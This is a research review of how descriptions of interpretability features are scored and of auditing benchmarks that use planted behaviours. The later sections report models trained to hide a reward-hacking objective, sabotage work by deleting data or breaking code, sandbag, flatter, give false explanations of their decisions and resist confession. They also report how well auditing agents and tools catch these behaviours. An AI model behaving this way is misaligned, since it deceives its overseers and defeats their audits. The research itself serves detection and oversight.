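Researchers used automatic scores to judge most of the contests between people and machines, and they also use them to compare SAEs. A high score is good evidence for a description only if people could use the description to predict the feature's activity and a bad description would have scored lower. Researchers have tested the first condition by comparing automatic scores with people's answers. They have tested the second by looking for high scores that don't depend on the quality of the description.

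### Agreement with people

The best evidence that a machine can stand in for human judges comes from image models. In a forced-choice task, participants see a set of images that strongly activate a neuron and a set that barely activate it. They choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. Guessing gives 50% correct answers, and a higher share means that people can recognise what the neuron responds to.

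Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how alike two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image q and a set of example images E. The method first calculates how much closer each new image is to the strongly activating examples, E⁺, than to the weakly activating ones, E⁻:

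Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

If q⁺ is the new image that strongly activates the neuron and q⁻ is the other one, the predicted probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and the constant α sets how confident the prediction is. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

The researchers compared this score with human answers about 767 units in nine image models and found a correlation of 0.80. Even a perfect score would have reached only about 0.82, because each human figure was a noisy estimate from about 30 answers. To see whether the score could predict new results, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two models and tested them with 236 people. The correlation was 0.85, but choosing extremes makes a high correlation easier to get, so 0.80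 is the better guide to ordinary units.

The agreement depends on the model that judges similarity. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) tested an older model, which matched people's choices only moderately well in a network's early layers (an AUC of up to 0.71) and less well in later ones. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes using similarity models for text and biological data too, but good agreement on images does not guarantee good agreement on other kinds of data.

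A machine that imitates people can benefit from the same shortcuts they do. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) found one such shortcut in the forced-choice task. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys, a participant can pick the new image that has no monkey without working out what the neuron responds to. The researchers reduced this problem by taking the weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones.

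Three experiments compared single neurons with learned directions, using answers from 392 of the 481 people recruited. The directions were found by non-negative matrix factorisation, an alternative to an SAE. For the image model ResNet50, people were right 78.8% of the time about neurons and 83.5% about directions. With the better-matched images, the figures were 76.2% and 85.1%. The advantage of directions grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, although different people took part in the two experiments.

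VGG16 scored higher than ResNet50 on the Machine Interpretability Score, 89.3% to 87.4%. In the study, people who were shown learned directions did better with ResNet50, 85.1% to 81.5%. But the machine score was for neurons, and with neurons people did about equally well on both models. The ranking changed mainly because people were looking at directions instead of neurons, so the change is weak evidence that the score predicts people's answers poorly.

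There is less evidence about written descriptions. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on the lists of numbers that represent questions and documents in medical search, and had a language model describe the features. Five medical experts read a description and a passage, then rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to be active. Their average ratings correlated at 0.81 with whether the feature was active, and were right for 27 of 30 passages. In the other three, the experts expected an active feature to be inactive.

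The researchers drew these 30 features from the 60 with the best automatic scores. Across a wider set of features, a language model's predictions had an average correlation of only about 0.44 with the truth. The experiment shows that experts can use descriptions that score well. Testing whether the score separates good descriptions from bad ones would have required giving the experts some that scored badly too. With only 30 passages, the experts' true accuracy could be between about 75% and 97%.

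### High scores without the description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen measured how well a simple rule could do on these tests without using the description. The main data were fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. A typical test has 20 excerpts that activate a feature and five that do not.

In an active excerpt, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest one. An inactive excerpt has no activations, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens, which is the average number of tokens with any activation per active excerpt, rounded up.

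Suppose every active excerpt has three tokens with activations of 10, 2 and 1, and the rest have 0. Only the first token reaches the 30% threshold, so each active excerpt gets one mark. But each inactive excerpt gets three marks, because three tokens in each active excerpt have some activation. Anyone who notices this can answer every question by counting the marks. In the real tests on features of GPT-2 Small, active excerpts had 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones had 3.6.

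Chen's rule answers "no" when an excerpt has the number of marks that the software gives to inactive excerpts, and "yes" otherwise. Over 1,001 tests of 500 randomly chosen features, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive excerpts) was 0.969. The language models that used the descriptions averaged 0.838. The rule is always right about inactive excerpts, so it was right about roughly 94% of the active ones.

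One objection is that applying the rule requires knowing how many marks the inactive excerpts have. Chen therefore tried another rule, which assigns "no" to the excerpts with the most marks in each test. It scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of features from Gemma-2-2B, its lead was inconclusive. Neuronpedia had also not stored which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks by running the same software again. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the excerpts in all 2,030 tests, which suggests it is accurate.

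Simulation tests also leak answers. Neuronpedia cuts its excerpts around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the middle token in 91.3% of active excerpts. OpenAI's 2023 files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts before the random ones. The table compares rules that exploit these patterns with scorers that had the description. One scorer is Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The fuzzing results are balanced accuracies, and the simulation results are correlations.

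| Test | Rule without the description | Rule's score | Scorer with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 features | Count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma features | Count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 features | Predict activity only on the middle token | 0.720 | 0.478 (Jev) |
| Simulation, OpenAI's neurons | Predict activity throughout the first five excerpts | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |

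GPT-4 did not see the order of OpenAI's files, so it could not have used the rule in the last row. That rule is still informative, because it contains nothing about individual tokens. A simulation score mixes credit for knowing which excerpts are active with credit for knowing which tokens are. Chen separates the two:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between those averages. The numbers η and η̂ measure how much of the variation in the real and predicted activations lies between excerpts, from 0 for none to 1 for all. For a description that conveys only the general topic of the active excerpts, the first term is zero and the second is at most η. For OpenAI's neurons, η averaged 0.288, so perfectly predicting each excerpt's average would have scored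 higher than GPT-4's token-by-token predictions.

### The wrong description as a control

These rules show that the test items contain clues to the answers, but not whether language models rely on those clues or use the description as intended. A direct check is to give the scorer the same items with a description of a different feature. The items and the scorer's general knowledge stay the same, so any fall in the score must come from the change in description.

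Chen made new excerpts by cutting ordinary web text at random positions around the active tokens. On these excerpts, the rule about the middle token scored 0.003. Jev averaged 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than the usual scorers, averaged 0.194 and 0.019 respectively, so both were clearly using the descriptions. About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from telling tokens apart within an excerpt. Jev's score here is therefore better evidence about the descriptions than its 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts, where a rule with no description scores 0.720.

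The language models behind the stored fuzzing scores do not seem to have counted marks. They accepted active excerpts about as often when the number of marks was typical of inactive ones. One of the two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 24 points less likely to accept an active excerpt if its middle token was unmarked, possibly because the model relied on position or because those excerpts were harder. When Chen redistributed the marks so that they gave no clue to the answer, the accuracy of the counting rule fell to 0.499, but that of the other model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001.

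The leak also does not prove that published rankings are wrong. Chen ranked 49 features by Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts and again on the new ones. The two rankings correlated at 0.732, which did not meet Chen's preset criterion for harm. This is weak reassurance, because the same test detected no harm in 200 trials in which Chen had added a misleading cue to the excerpts for half of the features. In the one case where Chen could recheck a published gap between two SAEs, removing the leak from the marks made almost no difference.

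The leak matters most to anyone who judges a score by its size alone. A fuzzing score of 0.84 looks high next to the 0.5 expected from guessing but low next to the 0.97 from counting. Scores also depend on details that readers seldom see. Jev scored 0.084 higher on 17-token excerpts than on 64-token ones, and centring the excerpts made almost no difference.

### Random networks and random directions

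Adebayo and colleagues had tested heatmaps by randomising the network behind them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions the same way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

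The scores from the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for the smallest models. As a control, the researchers fed the trained network fresh random numbers in place of every word, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows the test can at least detect a complete lack of pattern.

The high scores for random networks may be correct. Even a random network responds in much the same way each time it receives the same word. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on "stop", and "the word 'stop'" describes it accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks tended to be active on only one or a few different tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in deeper layers of the trained network, but not in those of the random ones. So a high score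 can show that a description is accurate without showing that the model learned anything worth describing.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting point throughout training. Descriptions of these features averaged 0.87 on a detection test, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

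This result is less damaging than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, or an angle of up to about 37 degrees. A direction can stay that close to its random start and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is high for this experiment's space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two unrelated directions usually have a similarity near 0, so the constrained features had plenty of room to learn. A stricter version randomly set and then froze the part of the SAE that determines which texts activate each feature, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

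The study still shows that a slightly higher average score does not establish that one SAE has found more meaningful features than another. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the measures, not a judgement of SAEs.

### Scores that change with the settings

A score can also change when nothing about the feature has. For *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, researchers scored about 250 features at a time in two language models, and varied one step of the procedure while keeping the others fixed. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

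ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score changes when the procedure changes. An ICC near 1 means the scores mostly reflect stable differences between features, and the researchers treat anything below 0.5 as poor. The table gives the results for the smaller model, Pythia-160M.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
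|---|---|---|---|
| The sample of activating excerpts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A good test should give similar scores to two descriptions with the same meaning. Simulation and detection largely did, but fuzzing did not. No test was reliable when the researchers drew a new sample of excerpts. In this model, the choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

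A stable average can hide changes in which features score best. Across four collections of texts, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Yet on simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two randomly chosen sets of ten would. A researcher who picks the top features for closer study may therefore be picking partly by luck. Comparing the descriptions does not reveal this, because they stayed similar even when their scores differed widely.

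Some of the variation is legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. However, scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text. The ICC is also low when the features' true scores are similar, because there is little variance between features. The study used one scorer and one layer of each model, so other set-ups may be more stable.

Repeating a test under different settings would not have exposed the leak that Chen found. If the marks reveal the answer every time, the scores can be stable and still provide little evidence about the descriptions.

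### Descriptions and what the model does

The earliest of these audits, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), examined the descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI that year. The researchers took 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they wrote sentences containing things its description covered and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large collection of texts for whatever else activated it.

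When a description implied that a neuron should be active, the neuron was active 64% of the time. The descriptions covered only 50% of the cases in which the neurons were active. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The descriptions still did far better than descriptions paired with random neurons, which predicted essentially no activity correctly.

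Among these neurons, the automatic score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test, so scores of 0.85 and 0.95 were not meaningfully different. The score may still be useful in general, since all 300 descriptions had scored between 0.8 and 1 and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

As the "don't stop" example showed, random excerpts seldom expose a description that is too broad. Huang and colleagues put a number on this with an invented case. A neuron is active on "2000" only, but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

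1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

The test would miss the error 99.5% of the time. A test built from the description would include "2001" in about half of its examples, so it would reveal the error immediately.

The vagueness of ordinary language makes errors harder to identify. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". If a neuron is described as responding to "mentions of pizza and related food items", a reader cannot tell whether it should be active on pasta. The score then depends on how the scorer interprets the phrase.

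The team also used activation patching to test whether the descriptions identified neurons that matter to the model's output. For example, if certain neurons carry the year, replacing their values on "The year after 2023 is" with their values from "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers ran such swaps on tasks such as converting units, changing verb tense and naming capital cities.

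Neurons were chosen by the scores of the relevant descriptions, by how closely their activity followed the relevant words, or at random. On most tasks, neurons chosen by description changed the answer about as often as random ones, though those for numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by their activity had far larger effects in every case, so there were relevant neurons that the descriptions had missed.

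The choice of single neurons partly explains the poor result. The researchers found no task on which changing one neuron was enough to change the answer, and the effects came from groups of hundreds. The descriptions also date from 2023 and cover a model from 2019. Newer systems such as ADAG also describe effects on the output. But a description that covers only what activates a feature still needs a causal test before anyone uses it to decide what to edit.

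### Controls to report with a score

Each of these failures suggests a comparison that researchers can publish next to the score.

| Control | What a bad result would mean |
|---|---|
| The best rule that ignores the description, on the same items | The items give away the answers |
| The same scorer with another feature's description | The scorer is not using the description |
| Features from a randomised network or a partly random SAE | The score does not show that training produced the feature |
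| A new sample of excerpts | The ranking of features depends on luck |
| New texts written to fit the description | The description is too broad |
| An intervention on the feature | The description does not explain the model's output |

The wrong-description control is probably the best place to start, because it needs no new data and works with any scorer. The rule that ignores the description takes even less compute, but someone has to think of the right rule. Better items reduce the need for such a rule. Chen recommends cutting excerpts at random positions, giving active and inactive excerpts the same pattern of marks, and reporting the part of a simulation score earned within excerpts.

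*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes that scores from repeated samples should have an ICC of at least 0.5, and that their lists of top features should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Meeting both thresholds shows that a score is repeatable, which is necessary for comparing SAEs fairly. The paper also recommends that researchers report the collection of texts, the explainer, the number of excerpts and how they chose them.

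Random baselines take more work because each one requires training another SAE, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one graphics processor. That is reasonable for someone who claims to have built a better SAE, but unnecessary for checking whether a particular label is accurate.

Researchers should also report human predictions alongside the score, using a sample of features from across the scoring range. If people predict activity well from descriptions that scored 0.9 and poorly from those that scored 0.6, the score is a fair guide to which descriptions people can use. If they do equally well with both, the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 reflects something about the scorer or the test that doesn't affect human predictions.

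## Tests of human and AI investigators on models with planted answers

Nobody knows the correct description of an ordinary feature, so checks on automatic scores can expose a bad test but can't supply the right answer. Researchers get around this by building a mechanism into a small network, or training a behaviour into a large one, and asking an investigator to find it. They can then score the investigator's report against what they planted, so the score doesn't depend on whether an expert finds the report convincing.

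### How an agent investigates

An interpretability agent, like the one in the SPAR project, works in a loop of observing, proposing, intervening and revising. Khan and colleagues give the example of a small network that reads a string of letters and reports the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The agent runs the network on several strings and observes that one component's activation differs between "x" and other letters. It proposes that the component detects "x". To test this, it copies the component's activation from an "x" to another letter, and vice versa. If the proposal is right, the network should count the wrong letters. If the output stays the same, the agent has to revise its proposal and test again.

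A planted answer is a fair test only if the agent has to find it by experiment. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looks for planted flaws in clinical models by sending them inputs and reading their predictions. The researchers hid the code that adds each flaw and removed file paths from the error messages. They also checked that each flawed model responds to every request in the same form as its sound counterpart. An agent may also have learned the answer in training. If it agrees with a published expert analysis, it may be recalling that analysis, a problem that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines.

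### Functions with known rules

In *FIND* (2023), an early test of this kind, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues wrote more than 2,000 functions that resemble parts of a neural network. Some were formulas, and some made changes to strings of letters. For others, a language model followed instructions to act like a neuron that responds to one topic, or like a component that retrieves a fact, such as a country's capital. Some functions had a hidden exception, such as returning no capital for countries in South America.

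The agent could not see the rule. It called the function on inputs of its choice, then wrote a description and, for formulas and strings, a program. To mark a formula, the researchers compared the agent's program g with the true function f over the numbers from −128 to 128. The agent passed if

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

where E is the average over x. GPT-4, the best of the four language models, passed on 33% of the formulas and wrote an exact program for 23% of the string functions. Its written descriptions of the string functions scored 0.82 on an easier test, in which a language model read the description and picked the matching example out of three. Guessing would score about 0.33. Many descriptions were therefore good enough to distinguish a function from two others but not to reproduce it. By the researchers' criteria, the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions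 adequately.

An agent can pass even the test for formulas while overlooking an exception. Suppose that f(x) is |x|, except between 0 and 10, where it is always 64. An agent that reported only |x| would have an error of about 0.02, well below the limit. The researchers asked agents to report such intervals separately and found that agents could miss them.

The agents' main weakness was their choice of inputs. On the functions that respond to a topic, GPT-4 scored 0.56 when it chose its own words and 0.89 when it ran no experiments but received ten examples from a list that people had compiled, two of them related to the topic. Agents tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which are no help in identifying a function that responds to *The New York Times*. On the functions that retrieve facts, GPT-4 scored 0.78 with its own experiments, 0.74 with the examples alone and 0.92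 with both. Part of the best automated result therefore came from people who knew which inputs would be informative.

### Circuits with known parts

In Khan and colleagues' benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, the planted answers are the roles of components inside small networks. Each network starts as a short program for a task such as counting, sorting or matching. A compiler turns the program into a network, and further training makes the parameters look more like those of an ordinary network while keeping each step of the program in the same component. The researchers therefore know the true roles of the benchmark's 163 components.

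Their agent, HYVE, receives the circuit and a few examples of what the network does. The table compares its results with four language models.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role chosen correctly from five categories | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Network's task identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
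| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The agents did better at choosing a category than at describing what a component does, partly because the grading of descriptions was strict. Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the researchers kept the lower grade because they considered crediting a false claim worse than undervaluing an incomplete one.

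Two people graded a sample of 17 components from ten tasks, without knowing which agent had written what. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two graders agree on 90% of items and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Kappa between the two people was 0.83 on descriptions and 0.96 on tasks. Between the language models' grades and the people's, it was 0.76 on descriptions and 0.80 on tasks. The automatic grades are therefore a reasonable substitute here, where graders can see the right answer.

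GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, often because of ordinary programming mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code but planned weaker tests. In one spam-detection network, a component detects individual spam words. An agent proposed that the component combines evidence from earlier words, and planned to disable part of it to see whether the network did worse. The network would do worse under either explanation, so the test could not distinguish them. HYVE allows three proposals per component, and if none survives, it keeps the last one as a tentative answer. This happened most often with Qwen3 Coder, which also scored lowest.

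An agent can name a network's task without learning how the network performs it. On 31 of the tasks, the researchers compared HYVE with Claude Code, a general programming agent that was free to choose its own method. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and identified about 77% of the tasks. But Claude Code ran an intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. The 83% in the table is therefore weaker evidence of mechanistic understanding than the scores for individual components.

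Khan and colleagues also ran HYVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, a circuit that nobody had planted. They established the components' reference roles with their own interventions, and three people graded the agents' descriptions.

| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

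Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the best descriptions of the planted circuits, but it did far worse than the other two on this natural circuit. It often mistook a signal that was only correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components from one circuit are too few to establish a general ranking, but they do show that success on planted circuits may not carry over to a natural one.

### People and agents in search of a hidden objective

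Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a whole model, without specifying which components should produce it. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a known problem, and investigators who have not been told what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams found it. The paper also cites another 2025 game, in which investigators who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were underperforming on purpose.

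Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that played the same game as the four teams. It could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features. In one run, the agent inspected the features, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by chatting with it. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, so the developers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

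Pooling can produce a gain of this size even if no single agent improves. If each run has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%. The hard part is then telling the right finding from the wrong ones.

Three successes among four human teams, compared with the agent's 42% success rate, are not enough to show that people are better. With so few teams, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The test also compared groups of researchers with a program, and Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, which may have inflated the agent's result. Some of the agent's failures were unlike human ones, such as losing track of a long investigation. Anthropic therefore warns that a tool that helps agents may not help people.

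This is still the closest that people and agents have come to taking the same test. People wrote and graded the puzzles in AgenticInterpBench but did not try to solve them, and only language models acted as investigators in FIND. One practical reason for the lack of a shared test is that human auditors cannot replay a game once they know the answer, and there are too few experts to run it dozens of times with new auditors.

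In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested people and agents working together. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two versions that were not saboteurs. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results and classify the five models.

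The researcher classified all five models correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by tossing a coin. For each saboteur, the researcher put the probability of sabotage above 97%. The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

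The agent needed this help partly because the two innocent models also behaved erratically. All three saboteurs' scores would have stood out against those of Anthropic's released model, which behaved better. The saboteurs also did not conceal their behaviour. The experiment shows how much the person helped the agent, but not the reverse, because nobody tried the task without the agent. It does support the division of labour that Barez and colleagues proposed, in which machines rank the evidence and people check part of it.

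### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

We can learn little about auditing in general from one hidden objective, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for AuditBench. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it.

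In a shorter account of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the first copies confessed on about 51% of test prompts if they were trained on documents, and on about 9% if they were trained on demonstrations. A second round of training taught the models not to confess. The stronger of two versions of this training penalised confessions directly and reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model being tested, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it submitted up to ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. Allowing ten guesses made the test lenient, because an agent could list common worries about AI, such as flattery, and sometimes be right without having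 learned anything about the model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
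| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. For example, one model gave uniformly positive feedback, but only to Anthropic's researchers, and an agent that could only chat with the model rarely noticed. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent learned what to test and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it.

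Five tools used the model's internals: two steering tools, an SAE, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict from them. The table shows how the five tools changed the agent's average success rate compared with chat alone.

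| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | About 34% either way |
| Documents | Stronger | Down by 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | Down by 3.8 points |

On average, the internal tools helped only on the easiest models and made results slightly worse on more secretive ones. A researcher who tested them only on the easiest models would therefore have recommended them wrongly for the others. The averages hide some successes. The chat-only agent discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in one of 16 runs, compared with eight when it had the SAE, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two tools that had a helper.

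*How to train your model organism* (2026), which used medical models with planted biases, also found that the value of internal tools depends on what researchers plant. All three of its internal tools helped an auditing agent find biases about race, but steering reduced the agent's success with biases about age by 0.21. Conversation worked best on the models that most readily stated their bias, with a correlation of 0.79.

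In AuditBench, agents also failed to use good evidence. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating. In two thirds of runs, agents that had the text completion tool without a helper never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents improve. Their results therefore measure a tool as used by one particular agent, and an expert might learn more from the same features.

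### When a model's own account is misleading

If a model's explanations of its decisions are truthful, an auditor has little need to look inside it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that controls for this. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. The planted rule was a decision tree that used one to four of them. Some copies were also trained to explain their decisions truthfully, some were trained to give a false explanation based on other facts, and the rest were not trained to give explanations.

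An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and wrote down the rule it inferred. Another language model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of the model's decisions that the rule predicted.

| Extra information | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
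| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

A truthful explanation was more useful than any internal tool. When the explanation was false or missing, the two attribution methods (the gradient and relevance patching) added about 3 to 5 points. The SAE and circuit tracing, which maps the connections between features, did not reliably help.

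Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let D be the decisions that the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision about it. The best possible gain in accuracy from W is at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If a truthful explanation has already given away the rule, I is zero and so is the gain. Benchmarks that leave out the model's own explanation can therefore make an internal tool look more useful than it would be in practice.

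The attribution methods did well because they measured which facts affected the decision. Relevance patching raised the agents' score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. It improved their predictions of the model's decisions much less, because predicting a decision also requires knowing the exact thresholds in the rule. The SAE features mostly did not separate the facts that mattered from those that were merely in the prompt, and a researcher looking only at the features' activity could tell the two apart no better than by guessing. The SAEs came from a public collection for the original model, so they may have missed what the new training changed.

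A simple program that never looked inside the model was competitive with even the successful methods. It considered only decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten decisions and took a vote among them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, almost equalling relevance patching in the third. Knowing what kind of rule to look for helped nearly as much as the best attribution, but auditors of real models seldom know this.

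### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect from a model's internals, because researchers usually add them with brief, narrow training that leaves traces in the model's activations. For instance, one model had been trained to keep a particular word secret. An auditor could find the word by checking which concepts were active just before the model replied and picking out one unrelated to the conversation.

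Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested internal tools on odd behaviour that nobody had planted (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026). A language-model agent searched ordinary models' replies to real users' prompts and investigated the surprising ones by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number. The code multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so with the values 10 and 2 it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which showed that the names had caused the mistake.

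Experiments like this provide known answers without anyone having to plant them. The researchers turned them into claims that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Another agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes in text any activation it receives.

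None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions about either model studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings did not change it. The agents did use the tools, which sometimes led them to the right answer but about as often misled them or left out what mattered.

The tools usually detected both the concept in the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom the link between them. Only 0.6% of the natural-language autoencoder's true claims explicitly stated a cause. In the random-number example, an auditor could learn that the model was representing a range and the word "max", both obvious from the prompt, and still not know that one of them had caused the error. Auditors can expose many planted secrets by detecting an out-of-place concept, but here the concepts all fitted the prompt.

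The experiment tested only tools that read activity. The researchers excluded steering and activation patching because an agent that can intervene could nearly run the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict. The finding is therefore not evidence against the kind of intervention HYVE uses.

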